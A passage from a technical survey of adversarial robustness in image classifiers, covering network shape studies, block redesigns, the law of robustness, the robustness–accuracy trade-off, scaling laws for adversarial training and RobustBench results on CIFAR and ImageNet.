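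The standard 5-5-5 layout came 45th. Networks with about 20 million parameters differed by up to 6 points, and some of them beat networks with more than 80 million. The top five all had only one or three blocks in the last stage. The best, 9-7-1, had 22 million parameters, about half as many as WRN-34-10.

Narrowing the last stage worked as well as shortening it. Reducing that stage's widening factor from 10 to 4 gave a network with 17 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 54.99%, compared with about 52% for WRN-34-10. Narrowing either of the first two stages lowered robust accuracy, and removing the last stage lowered it by 2 points. Combining the best depths with the best widths brought no further gain.

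Hanxun Huang and colleagues then scaled the 10-10-4 layout up and down.

| Widening factors | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-2.5-1 | 1.07 million | 80.61% | 50.90% |
| 5-5-2 | 4.27 million | 84.31% | 54.07% |
| 10-10-4 | 17.05 million | 87.00% | 54.99% |
| 15-15-6 | 38.33 million | 87.68% | 55.33% |
| 20-20-8 | 68.12 million | 88.12% | 55.35% |

The first fourfold increase in parameters adds over 3 points, the next adds 0.9, and the last adds less than 0.4. These networks trained on only the 50,000 original images, which probably limits what the larger ones can gain.

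The new layout's advantage is smaller under AutoAttack than under PGD. The group compared the largest network in the table, WRN-34-R, with a WRN-34-12 that has almost the same number of parameters. With standard adversarial training, WRN-34-R led by 2.26 points under PGD but by only 0.85 under AutoAttack. Its AutoAttack lead was 1.63 points with TRADES and 0.60 with 500,000 extra photographs. The group also chose the layout using its PGD results on the test images, which slightly biases the comparison in its favour.

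Networks with the same number of parameters can need different amounts of computation. A weight in the first stage is applied at 1,024 positions in the image and a weight in the last stage at only 64, so moving capacity to earlier stages makes the network slower. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2022), a study by another group, reports that WRN-34-R needs 19.1 billion operations per image and WRN-34-12 needs 9.6 billion. Part of the gain may therefore come from the additional computation.

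Hanxun Huang and colleagues also explain their result with Lipschitz constants. For a network with independent Gaussian weights, they proved that the expected constant is at most

$$\prod_{j=1}^{n}\big(\sqrt{h_{j-1}}+\sqrt{h_j}\big)\,\sigma_j,$$

where $h_j$ is the width of layer $j$ and $\sigma_j$ the standard deviation of its weights. The limit grows with width and, usually, exponentially with depth. This suggests that a smaller network should be more stable wherever the cut is made, yet in the experiments only cuts in the last stage helped. When the group narrowed the first stage, the measured constant of that stage fell, but the constant of the whole network did not. They conjecture that the last stage has more influence because it is closest to the output. The theorem does not show this, and trained weights are not independent Gaussian numbers.

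### Depth against width at equal cost

Shihua Huang and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed amount of computation between depth and width. They first trained 343 networks with different depths per stage and 512 with different widths. Total depth and total width had little correlation with robust accuracy, but their distribution across the stages mattered. The best networks had about half as many blocks in the last stage as in each of the others, which agrees with the 2021 study.

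They then varied depth against width at fixed computational budgets, measuring the balance as

$$r_D = \frac{\sum_i D_i}{\sum_i D_i + \sum_i W_i},$$

where $D_i$ is the number of blocks in stage $i$ and $W_i$ its widening factor. Robust accuracy rose until $r_D$ reached about 0.7 and then fell quickly.

In *Robust Principles*, Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023) reached a similar recommendation with a different measure. They divided each stage's number of channels by its number of blocks, then averaged this ratio over all stages except the last. Among randomly chosen networks of about 26 million parameters, trained on ImageNet with a fast method, the most robust had average ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. By both measures, the usual wide residual networks are too wide for their depth.

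| Network | Depth share $r_D$ (best: about 0.7) | Channels per block (best: 7.5 to 13.5) |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 0.29 | 60 |
| WRN-34-10 | 0.33 | 48 |
| WRN-70-16 | 0.41 | 35 |
| WRN-94-16 | 0.48 | 26 |
| WRN-82-8 | 0.62 | 15 |

WRN-82-8, the third entry on the leaderboard, comes closest to both recommendations. It has 13 blocks per stage and 128, 256 and 512 channels. The formula used earlier gives

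$$10(16\cdot128+128\cdot256+256\cdot512)+9\cdot25\,(128^2+256^2+512^2)\approx 79.1\text{ million}$$

parameters, and the few weights outside the stages do not change the rounded figure. WRN-82-8 has a robust accuracy of 71.59% and the best plain WRN-70-16 has 70.69%, so the more robust network has less than a third of the parameters.

WRN-82-8 trained on 300 million generated images and WRN-70-16 on 50 million, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of shape. Still, it shows that a network of 79 million parameters can exceed 71%. WRN-94-16, which comes from the same paper as WRN-82-8 and also trained on 300 million images, has 4.6 times as many parameters and is 2.12 points more robust, again about one point per doubling of parameters.

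*RobArch* (2023), an earlier study by most of the researchers behind *Robust Principles*, also found that a shallow last stage helps, and that networks with three or four stages are more robust than those with five or six. But combining its three best width settings in one network reduced robustness, so settings that help individually may not help together.

### What goes inside a block

Shihua Huang and colleagues also redesigned the residual block. They replaced its two 3×3 convolutions with a bottleneck, which reduces the number of channels with a 1×1 convolution, applies a 3×3 convolution, and expands the channels again. They then split the middle convolution into groups of channels, with each group using the previous group's output, and called this design hierarchical convolution.

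Their last addition was a form of squeeze-and-excitation. This component averages each channel over the image, feeds the averages through a small network, and uses the result to strengthen or weaken whole channels. It lowered robust accuracy when added in the usual way. The group suspected that it changed some channels too much, so they added a shortcut around it.

Every network tested was the size of WRN-70-16, with about 265 million parameters. Under PGD, robust accuracy rose from 56.78% with the standard block to 57.49% with the bottleneck. Splitting the convolution into parallel groups added almost nothing. Hierarchical convolution brought robust accuracy to 59.48%, and squeeze-and-excitation with the shortcut brought it to 60.48%.

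The group's RobustResNets combine the new block with the new balance of depth and width. In the following comparison, models were trained with TRADES and tested with AutoAttack, and the results are averaged over three runs.

| Operations per image | Wide residual network | Robust accuracy | RobustResNet | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 5 billion | WRN-28-10, 36.5 million parameters | 51.66% | A1, 19.2 million | 54.42% |
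| about 10 billion | WRN-34-12, 66.5 million | 51.97% | A2, 39.0 million | 55.49% |
| about 19 billion | WRN-46-14, 128 million | 52.63% | A3, 75.9 million | 55.84% |
| about 39 billion | WRN-70-16, 267 million | 52.80% | A4, 147 million | 56.29% |

Going from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16 gains 1.1 points, while redesigning the network without changing how much compute it uses gains about 3. The smallest RobustResNet beats WRN-70-16, which has 14 times as many parameters.

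But these networks trained for only 100 epochs without weight averaging. With longer training, weight averaging and CutMix, a plain WRN-70-16 reaches 60.07% without added images. Shihua Huang and colleagues report 61.1% for their best network without added images, about one point higher. With extra photographs, their leaderboard entry reaches 65.79%, slightly below the 65.87% of a plain WRN-70-16.

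Peng and colleagues found that ordinary squeeze-and-excitation does help, as long as the small network inside it is not too small. They tested it on WRN-22-10, dividing the number of channels inside the component by a reduction ratio between 2 and 64. AutoAttack accuracy was 48.38% without the component, 49.14% with a ratio of 2, 48.89% with 16 and 47.44% with 64. They attribute the earlier negative result to its ratio of 16. But in their own test a ratio of 16 raised accuracy by half a point, so something else must also differ between the two studies.

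The two groups also disagree about activation functions. Smooth alternatives to ReLU, such as SiLU, avoid its kink at zero, which may give the attack and the training more useful gradients. Peng and colleagues found that SiLU consistently helped. Shihua Huang and colleagues found that ReLU was usually as good or better in short training runs, and that SiLU outperformed it only with longer training and weight averaging. Smooth functions also needed a particular treatment of the batch-normalisation weights. The advantage of a smooth activation thus seems to depend on the rest of the training setup.

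### How much of the gain survives at the top

Peng and colleagues redesigned networks to fall within their depth-to-width range and to use squeeze-and-excitation, SiLU and a wider initial convolution. They trained these networks with several training methods and compared them with ordinary ones under AutoAttack.

| Network | Training | Ordinary | Redesigned | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | Standard adversarial training | 48.45% | 51.96% | 3.51 |
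| WRN-28-10 | TRADES | 51.79% | 52.10% | 0.31 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million generated images | 61.66% | 65.11% | 3.45 |
| WRN-70-16 | Standard adversarial training | 50.19% | 52.13% | 1.94 |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million generated images | 65.02% | 66.33% | 1.31 |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million generated images | 70.69% | 71.07% | 0.38 |

The gain of 3.45 points is probably an overestimate. It is measured from a baseline of 61.66%, but Wang and colleagues, whose recipe Peng and colleagues used, reported 63.35% for an ordinary WRN-28-10 with one million generated images. Measured from that figure, the gain is 1.76 points.

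On WRN-70-16, the gain shrinks as the training improves. With 50 million generated images, the redesigned network classifies only 38 more test images correctly, which is less than the standard error of a single score. The gain looks larger under PGD, where the redesigned network was ahead by 1.39 points. An improved block seems to help most when the network is small or the training is weak, and there is little evidence that it helps a large, well-trained network.

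### The law of robustness

Some theory says that robustness requires size. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a model with too few parameters cannot both fit noisy training data and be smooth. Suppose there are $n$ training examples with $d$ input values each, and labels between −1 and 1 that contain some random noise. A model with $p$ parameters fits the data better than the noise level if its average squared error on the training examples is smaller than the variance of the noise. To do so by a margin of $\eta$, it must have memorised part of the noise. With probability at least $1-\delta$, any such model $f$ has a Lipschitz constant of at least

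$$\mathrm{Lip}(f)\ \ge\ \frac{\eta}{2^9\sqrt{c}}\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p\log(60WJ/\eta)+\log(4/\delta)}}.$$

Here $W$ limits the size of the weights, $J$ measures how fast the output changes with the weights, and $c$ describes the distribution of the inputs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit is $\sqrt{nd/p}$. A smooth fit therefore needs around $nd$ parameters, although $n$ can be enough for a fit that is not smooth.

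The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of some high-dimensional distributions, such as Gaussians. Under these distributions, a smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) states the property as a bound on the probability that a bounded function with Lipschitz constant $L$ differs from its mean by $t$ or more, which is at most $2\exp(-dt^2/2cL^2)$.

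To memorise noise, however, a function's values must rise and fall with the noise in the individual labels. For one fixed function, Bubeck and Sellke showed that the chance of a sufficient match is at most about $\exp(-\eta^2nd/10^4cL^2)$. A finite list of functions, whose length grows roughly like $e^{p}$ up to a logarithm in the exponent, approximates every function that a model with $p$ parameters can represent. If $nd/L^2$ is much larger than $p$, the list is unlikely to contain a match. A model that fits the noise must therefore have an $L$ of at least about $\sqrt{nd/p}$.

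For CIFAR-10, $nd$ is $50{,}000\times3{,}072$, or about 154 million, which lies between the parameter counts of WRN-34-10 and WRN-70-16. The theorem does not show that a robust network needs this many parameters. It requires $n\eta^2$ to be at least $9^4\log(8/\delta)$, so with 50,000 images and a 10% chance of failure, $\eta$ must be at least 0.76. But $\eta$ cannot exceed the variance of the noise, which is 1 for labels chosen by coin flips and much lower for CIFAR-10's far more reliable labels.

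Even without this condition, the limit would be too weak to matter. For WRN-28-10, $\sqrt{nd/p}$ is about 2, and dividing it by $2^9$ gives about 0.004. If a typical image has length one and $c$ is about one, a classifier that separates two classes needs a Lipschitz constant of around 1 anyway.

The law also does not determine how training uses the parameters. It implies that small models that fit noise cannot be smooth, but large ones may be just as unsmooth, so it is compatible with Boxi Wu and colleagues' finding that wider networks were less stable. Finally, the law concerns the largest slope of the function anywhere, while robust accuracy depends on how the function behaves close to real images.

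Later papers relax the theorem's assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* proves versions that do not assume isoperimetry, which photographs may not satisfy. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers models with several outputs, such as classifiers, and training examples that depend on one another. Its version of the original theorem has slightly different constants, but CIFAR-10 would still need a noise variance of at least 0.64.

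### Initialisation

In another line of theory, width and depth can help or hurt robustness depending on how training starts. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness in deep learning*, studied average robustness rather than robustness against the worst change. They proved that more width reduces average robustness when a network has few parameters for its data and improves it when the network has many.

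The effect of depth on robustness depends on the initialisation, the rule for drawing the random starting weights. Zhu and colleagues found that in lazy training, where the weights hardly move from their starting values, depth improves robustness with LeCun initialisation but reduces it with He initialisation, which gives the starting weights twice the variance. This is probably because the signal in a ReLU network shrinks from layer to layer with LeCun initialisation, so a deeper network starts out less sensitive to changes in its input.

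He initialisation is a common choice for residual networks, so this result would suggest keeping them shallow. But in experiments by Shihua Huang and colleagues and by Peng and colleagues, deep and narrow networks did better for the same amount of computation. Those networks had shortcuts and batch normalisation, which keep the signal at a steady size, and adversarial training moves the weights far from their initial values.

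## What does robustness cost, and how much further can scaling take it?

Robust networks make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary networks do, and each step of their training takes about nine times as much computation. Papers on robust training seldom report the loss of accuracy, because they compare a new network with earlier robust ones. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel calculated this loss for all 186 entries in RobustBench's four tables. The table below shows the average gaps in clean accuracy, in percentage points. The last column includes only networks whose exact architecture has a published accuracy after ordinary training.

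| Dataset and limit | Gap to the best ordinary network | Gap to a matched architecture | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 |
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 |

The averages include old and unusual networks. The best ordinary CIFAR-10 network has an accuracy of 99.50%. The small provably robust network is 54.77 points less accurate, and the ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks are 5.85 points less accurate on average. Someone deciding whether to use a robust network needs this comparison with the best alternative, while the matched comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of adversarial training.

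Matching robust networks to ordinary ones is difficult, because nobody has published the accuracy of many large networks under ordinary training. Bunzel found exact matches for 90 networks and used a related architecture as a proxy for another 94. The proxy for WRN-70-16 is WRN-40-8, with an accuracy of 95.34%. This is lower than the 96.0% Bunzel uses for the much smaller WRN-28-10, so the figures probably understate how much accuracy the largest networks lose when trained for robustness. Even exact matches are uncertain, because RobustBench lists an ordinary WRN-28-10 at 94.78%, and using that figure instead of 96.0% changes the gap by more than a percentage point.

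On CIFAR-100, the proxy appears to be wrong. Bunzel reports that a WRN-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy is 20.21 points below its reference, which implies a reference accuracy of 95.34%. That is the accuracy of WRN-40-8 on CIFAR-10, whereas the CIFAR-100 reference for WRN-28-10 is 80.75%. The largest gap in the comparison, 34.48 points, is also consistent with this error. RobustBench lists six CIFAR-100 networks based on WRN-70-16 alone. If all six have the wrong reference, replacing it with 80.75% lowers the average gap from 17.47 to about 15.2 points. The average gap for the exact matches is 13.96 points, but there are only ten of them.

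### Is the loss of accuracy inevitable?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a problem in which no amount of data removes the trade-off between standard and robust accuracy. The label $y$ is +1 or −1. One strong feature equals $y$ 95% of the time and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the $d$ weak features is drawn from a Gaussian with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1.

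With $d = 10{,}000$ and $\eta = 0.03$, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the average of all of them has mean $0.03y$ and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign gives the correct label more than 99% of the time. An attacker who may change every feature by 0.06 hardly affects the strong feature but can move the mean of the weak features to $-0.03y$, and the sign of their average is then wrong more than 99% of the time.

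Tsipras and colleagues proved that if the strong feature is right with probability $p$, any classifier with a clean accuracy of $1-\delta$ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

For $p = 0.95$ and a clean accuracy of 99%, accuracy under attack is at most 19%. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases. A classifier with a 1% error rate can misclassify at most a fifth of these, so in at least four fifths it must follow the weak features against the strong one. When an attacker reverses the weak features of an example whose strong feature is right, the features conflict in the same way, and the classifier follows the weak ones to the wrong label at least four fifths of the time. It is therefore right on at most a fifth of the 95%, or 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without an attack.

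Photographs may not resemble this problem. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the distance between CIFAR-10 images of different classes. Any two training images from different classes differ by at least 0.212 in some pixel value, and a test image differs from every training image of another class by at least 0.220. The attacker can change each pixel value by at most 0.031, so the altered versions of images from different classes are far from overlapping.

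Yang and colleagues proved that if classes are at least $2r$ apart, a perfectly accurate classifier exists that also withstands all changes up to size $r$. It gives each picture the class of the nearest possible image. An altered picture stays within $r$ of its own class and at least $r$ away from every other, so the answer remains correct. But building this classifier requires every possible image of each class, and the proof doesn't show how to learn it from 50,000 examples. Yang and colleagues blamed the gap between this result and practice on current training methods, especially their poor generalisation. On two image datasets, they improved both clean and robust test accuracy by combining TRADES with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training.

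Pang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Robustness and Accuracy Could Be Reconcilable by (Proper) Definition*, attributed part of the trade-off between robustness and accuracy to the training objective. If an ambiguous picture has an 80% probability of showing a cat and a permitted change lowers the true probability to 70%, standard adversarial training still uses 80% as the target for the altered picture. It would therefore penalise even a network that output the true probabilities. Pang and colleagues proposed using the altered picture's true probabilities as the target instead.

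Nobody knows those probabilities for real images, but for any distance that obeys the triangle inequality, the old and new objectives differ by at most a constant that depends only on the data. Pang and colleagues therefore replaced the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the squared error, which is the square of such a distance. With one million generated images, their WRN-28-10 reached 88.61% clean and 61.04% robust accuracy, compared with 85.97% and 60.73% for Rebuffi and colleagues' earlier recipe.

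Much of the gain in clean accuracy came from a lower TRADES weight. With the squared error, lowering $\beta$ from 6 to 2 raised clean accuracy by 2.64 points and lowered robust accuracy by only 0.65. In the original TRADES experiments on a small network without generated images, a similar reduction lowered robust accuracy slightly more than it raised clean accuracy. The trade-off seems to depend heavily on network size and the amount of data.

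On the leaderboard, clean accuracy rose from 87.14% for the network of Mądry and colleagues to 93.68% for today's WRN-94-16, and robust accuracy rose too. Part of the early loss in clean accuracy must therefore have come from limited data, small networks or poor training. Pang and colleagues accept that some trade-off between clean and robust accuracy remains when data are finite. It is still unknown whether unlimited data would remove it for photographs, because the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues applies to their artificial distribution and the theorem of Yang and colleagues assumes that the classes are separated across all possible images.

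### Mixing an accurate network with a robust one

Another way to reduce the loss is to combine two finished networks. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, averaged the class probabilities of an ordinary network $g$ and a robust network $h$:

$$(1-\alpha)\,g(x) + \alpha\,h(x), \qquad \tfrac12 \le \alpha \le 1.$$

The mixture works because robust networks tend to be more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even under attack. Bai and colleagues first replace the ordinary network's output with probability 1 for its preferred class and 0 for the rest. The mixture then keeps the robust network's answer whenever that answer's probability under the robust network exceeds every other class's by more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$.

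If $\alpha$ is 0.8, for example, the required lead is 0.25. Suppose the ordinary network gives "dog" a probability of 1, while the robust one gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.3. The mixture gives "cat" 0.48 and "dog" 0.44, so it predicts "cat". If the robust network instead gives "cat" 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the mixture gives them 0.40 and 0.52, so it predicts "dog".

Before mixing, Bai and colleagues rescale the robust network's scores with a function that increases large leads and reduces small ones. They choose the function's three parameters and $\alpha$ together by grid search, so neither network needs further training. On CIFAR-10, the robust network is Peng and colleagues' redesigned WRN-70-16.

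| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Robust component alone | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| MixedNUTS | 95.19% | 69.71% |

The mixture corrects more than a quarter of the robust network's errors on clean images but lowers robust accuracy by 1.36 points. On CIFAR-100, it gains 7.86 points of clean accuracy and loses 0.87 points of robust accuracy. It needs both networks at once, which together have about 500 million parameters.

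The single vote blocks the ordinary network's gradient, so standard AutoAttack could fail for the same reason it did on MeanSparse. Bai and colleagues therefore used an attack adapted to the mixture, which lowered the CIFAR-10 score from 70.08% to 69.71%. The mixture's structure also supports the result, because the mixture cannot fail anywhere in the ball if the robust network keeps the required lead throughout it, whatever the ordinary network does. Images that only the ordinary network classifies correctly have no such protection, so the method mainly recovers clean accuracy on images that were already vulnerable.

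### Why adversarial training takes nine times the computation

Most of the extra computation goes into making the attacks. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, counted the work in one TRADES training step with ten PGD steps. Their unit is one forward pass, which computes the scores for an image.

| Part of the training step | Forward passes or equivalent |
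|---|---|
| Scores of the clean image, for use in the attack | 1 |
| Ten attack steps, each with a forward pass and a gradient for the pixels | 20 |
| Scores of the clean and the attacked image, for the loss | 2 |
| Gradient for the weights, computed through both images | 4 |
| Total | 27 |

An ordinary training update takes about as much compute as three forward passes, one for the forward pass itself and about two for the gradient of the weights. An adversarial training update takes the equivalent of 27, about nine times as much. Reusing the clean scores would save one pass, but the ten attack steps would still take most of the compute.

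Bartoldson and colleagues found that training a network with $N$ parameters on $D$ images, counting repeats, takes about $7{,}822\,ND$ arithmetic operations, compared with $6ND$ under the usual rule for language models. The figure is much larger partly because a convolution applies each weight at many positions in the image. In WRN-28-10 the average is about 145 positions, each with one multiplication and one addition. The remaining factor is about 27, since $27 \times 2 \times 145 = 7{,}830$.

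### A formula for robust loss

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how best to use this computation and how far more of it could raise robustness. They trained eight wide residual networks, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images had seven levels of quality, with FIDs from 35.54 (worst) to 1.65 (best). They trained each network on almost every image only once, so longer training required more images.

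They then fitted formulas to the networks' loss on attacked test images. Their main one, with the fitted numbers inserted, is

$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}.$$

The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, and halving it takes about 18 times as many parameters. The second is the loss due to limited data, and halving it takes about 20 times as many images. The third is a floor that neither more parameters nor more images can lower. Lower-quality images raise this floor and shrink the second term, so adding more of them helps less.

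Bartoldson and colleagues first estimated the five basic constants from 40 runs on the best images, then the two exponents for image quality from three other image sets. The fitted formula also predicted the losses on two sets that they had held back. They excluded networks with fewer than 100 million parameters that had trained on more than 10 million good images, because these did worse than the formula predicts.

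A straight line, fitted separately, converts the loss into accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack:

$$\text{robust accuracy} = 1.2575 - 0.7496\,L.$$

For a network with 366 million parameters, 500 million images and an FID of 1.65, the three terms are 0.059, 0.075 and 0.561. Their sum, 0.695, corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 74%. The WRN-94-16, which roughly matches these conditions, scores 73.71% under AutoAttack. AutoAttack usually gives a score about one point lower than this PGD attack.

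### The best use of a fixed budget

With a fixed budget of operations, a larger network has to train on fewer images, and minimising the formula under this constraint gives the best balance between the two. The best network size grows as the budget to the power 0.48 and the best number of images as the budget to the power 0.52, so both should roughly double when the budget quadruples. Two other methods gave similar results for good images. With poor images, most of any extra computation should go into a larger network.

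By this standard, the previous record network was too large. Wang and colleagues had trained a WRN-70-16, with 267 million parameters, on 100 million images, counting repeats. For the same computation, the formula gives an optimum of about 93 million parameters and 290 million images. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this with the WRN-82-8, which has 79 million parameters. It beat the WRN-70-16 by 0.9 points and needs less than a third of the computation to classify an image. The balance does not have to be exact, since halving the best network size raises the computation needed for training by only about 10%.

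The WRN-94-16 used roughly $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ operations, about seven times as many as the WRN-82-8, but gained only about two points. Bartoldson and colleagues trained it on 300 million different images from three generators, repeating many of them for a total of 500 million, and mixed in one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven generated ones. Another network trained on generated images alone, using each one once, and still reached 71.7%.

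### How firm is the 90% ceiling?

If the network and the dataset both grow without limit, only the floor remains, which corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 84% with the best generator in the study. Bartoldson and colleagues report a ceiling of about 90%, but this assumes a perfect generator, with an FID of zero. They estimate that even with such a generator, reaching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take around $10^{30}$ operations. That is about 700 million times the computation of the record run, and would take 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024.

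The compute estimate is sound enough to rule out scaling this recipe alone as a practical route to 90%. The ceiling is much less certain. Bartoldson and colleagues also fitted a second formula, in which poor data quality limits the benefit of more images. This formula covers all seven levels of quality, and its floor for perfect images is 0.52 instead of 0.48. The same straight line converts 0.52 to 87%, so the choice of formula alone changes the ceiling by three points.

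Both figures are also long extrapolations. The main formula gives a loss of about 0.73 for the largest network trained with the most and best images in the original experiments, far above either floor. A perfect FID is a further extrapolation, and Wang and colleagues found that a lower FID does not always make images more useful for training. The formulas also describe only wide residual networks trained with TRADES, and a better architecture or training method could change every constant in them.

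Later evidence supports the diminishing returns but neither confirms nor rules out the predicted ceiling. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) found that each doubling of the data improved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 less than the previous doubling. Because this is certified accuracy, weak attacks cannot explain the pattern. The top leaderboard scores and the score of Wu, Song and colleagues' transformer are still too far below 84% to test the prediction.

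Outside image classification, scale has looked more helpful. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much adversarial training text classifiers needed to keep an attack's success rate at or below 10%. Larger models needed less relative to the computation used for their pretraining. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that vision-language models, which process both images and text, can become more robust by using more computation when they answer, if their training prepared them for it. Most of the models it tested were small. Neither result gives a new ceiling for CIFAR-10, but both concern uses of computation that Bartoldson and colleagues' formulas leave out.

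### When an attacked horse looks like a dog

A ceiling below 100% would make sense if some attacked images no longer showed their original class. To test this, Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 test images that the WRN-94-16 got wrong under AutoAttack, including the few hundred it misclassified without any attack. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions first and then the originals, rating their confidence in each label as low or high. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions.

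On average, the three people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly, roughly 25 percentage points lower than for the originals. GPT-4 labelled 44% correctly. Assuming people would label the other 7,371 attacked images perfectly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%. This is almost exactly the predicted ceiling for perfect data, and Bartoldson and colleagues take the agreement as support for both figures.

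An attacked image counted as valid if two of the four labellers were right, or if one was right with high confidence. Of the 2,629 images, 727 were invalid. In 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the labellers gave the same wrong answer, such as "dog" for an altered image of a horse. The other invalid images showed no clear object.

The examples are convincing evidence that a change of 8/255 can alter what people see in a 32-by-32-pixel image. The percentages are much less reliable. The three labellers were colleagues who knew the project, and they mislabelled more than a tenth of the unaltered originals, so some of their errors have nothing to do with the attack. But nobody checked the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly. The attack was also designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might do more damage. The match with the predicted ceiling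 could therefore be partly a coincidence.

### Is 100% still the right target?

The human study does not prove Bartoldson and colleagues' conclusion that perfect robustness is impossible. An altered photograph of a horse may look like a dog, but it still lies within 8/255 of the original, and Yang and colleagues found no CIFAR-10 image of another class anywhere near that close. A classifier could in principle keep the original label for every permitted change and score 100% on the test set, but it would have to label some pictures "horse" that people see as dogs.

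A perfect score is therefore possible in principle but no longer clearly desirable. At this limit, permitted changes can alter the true class of some images, contrary to the assumption that Pang and colleagues share with most of the field. The problem may also affect training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an image of a horse that could pass for a dog after only the ten-step attack used in training, and the network still has to learn the label "horse" for it.

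They propose removing invalid images from the benchmark, which raises the WRN-94-16's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. But the adjusted score is biased in this network's favour, because people examined only the images on which it failed, and removing failures always raises the score. Attacking another network would produce different images, and people would need to check those too for a fair comparison.

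Invalid images account for only 28% of the WRN-94-16's failures. In the other 1,902 cases, enough labellers still recognised the original class for the image to count as valid, so there is still much real robustness to gain. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) state that the changes that fool networks do not fool people. This is true of most of the WRN-94-16's failures, but not all of them.

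They suggest a geometric reason for the remaining weakness. They collected many images by starting from random noise and changing the pixels until a network assigned a chosen class a probability above 90%. For an ordinary WRN-28-10, these images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real images of one class varied in only about 10. If the images a network classifies as "cat" extend in almost every direction, a small change to any picture of a dog can make the network classify it as "cat".

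Across 18 networks, those with fewer such directions had higher robust accuracy, but even the most robust was still far from the figure for real images. This correlation does not show that reducing the number of directions would make a network robust. The 90% threshold is also well above the 60% to 70% confidence that robust networks typically have in their correct answers, and the images that meet it may not be typical of what these networks recognise as a cat.

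## Do the findings hold for larger images and other architectures?

CIFAR-100 has the same number of 32-by-32 training images as CIFAR-10 but divides them into 100 classes, with 500 images in each instead of 5,000. The WRN-70-16 that Wang, Pang and colleagues trained with 50 million generated images leads RobustBench's CIFAR-100 table, with 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the same design trained with a similar recipe reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy.

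The lower clean accuracy explains only part of the drop. The network withstands the attacks on 76% of the images it classifies correctly in CIFAR-10, but on only 57% in CIFAR-100. In CIFAR-100, an attacker has 99 wrong classes to aim for instead of nine, and some classes are closely related, such as maple and oak trees.

The shortage of images per class probably matters too. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training*, extra photographs raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-70-16 on CIFAR-100 from 30.03% to 36.88%, a relative improvement of 23%, compared with 15% on CIFAR-10. But even with 50 million generated images, or 500,000 per class, the best network is still 28 points behind its CIFAR-10 counterpart. More images of the same kind therefore seem unlikely to close the gap, although a generator trained on only 500 photographs per class may produce less varied images.

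Larger networks are more robust on CIFAR-100, as they are on CIFAR-10. When Rebuffi and colleagues trained with one million generated images, robust accuracy rose from 28.50% for an 18-layer network to 32.06% for WRN-28-10 and 34.64% for WRN-70-16.

### Who leads on ImageNet?

ImageNet is a bigger change. It has 1,000 classes, and networks usually receive its photographs at 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers per image, 49 times as many as in CIFAR. RobustBench halves the perturbation limit to 4/255 and tests on 5,000 images.

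Most of the leading networks belong to two newer families, ConvNeXt and Swin. ConvNeXt is a modernised residual network that still uses convolutions. Swin is a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and combines information between them through a mechanism called attention. Swin restricts attention to small windows of the picture, while the basic vision transformer, ViT, applies it to all patches at once. The following are the top seven entries in the model tables of Croce and colleagues in May 2026, along with the two best wide residual networks.

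| Rank | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Swin-L, trained with MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| 2 | Swin-L | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| 3 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 58.92% |
| 4 | ConvNeXtV2-L and Swin-L, combined by MixedNUTS | 81.48% | 58.50% |
| 5 | ConvNeXt-L | 78.02% | 58.48% |
| 6 | ConvNeXt-L with MeanSparse | 77.92% | 58.22% |
| 7 | ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem | 77.00% | 57.70% |
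| 17 | RaWRN-101-2 | 73.44% | 48.94% |
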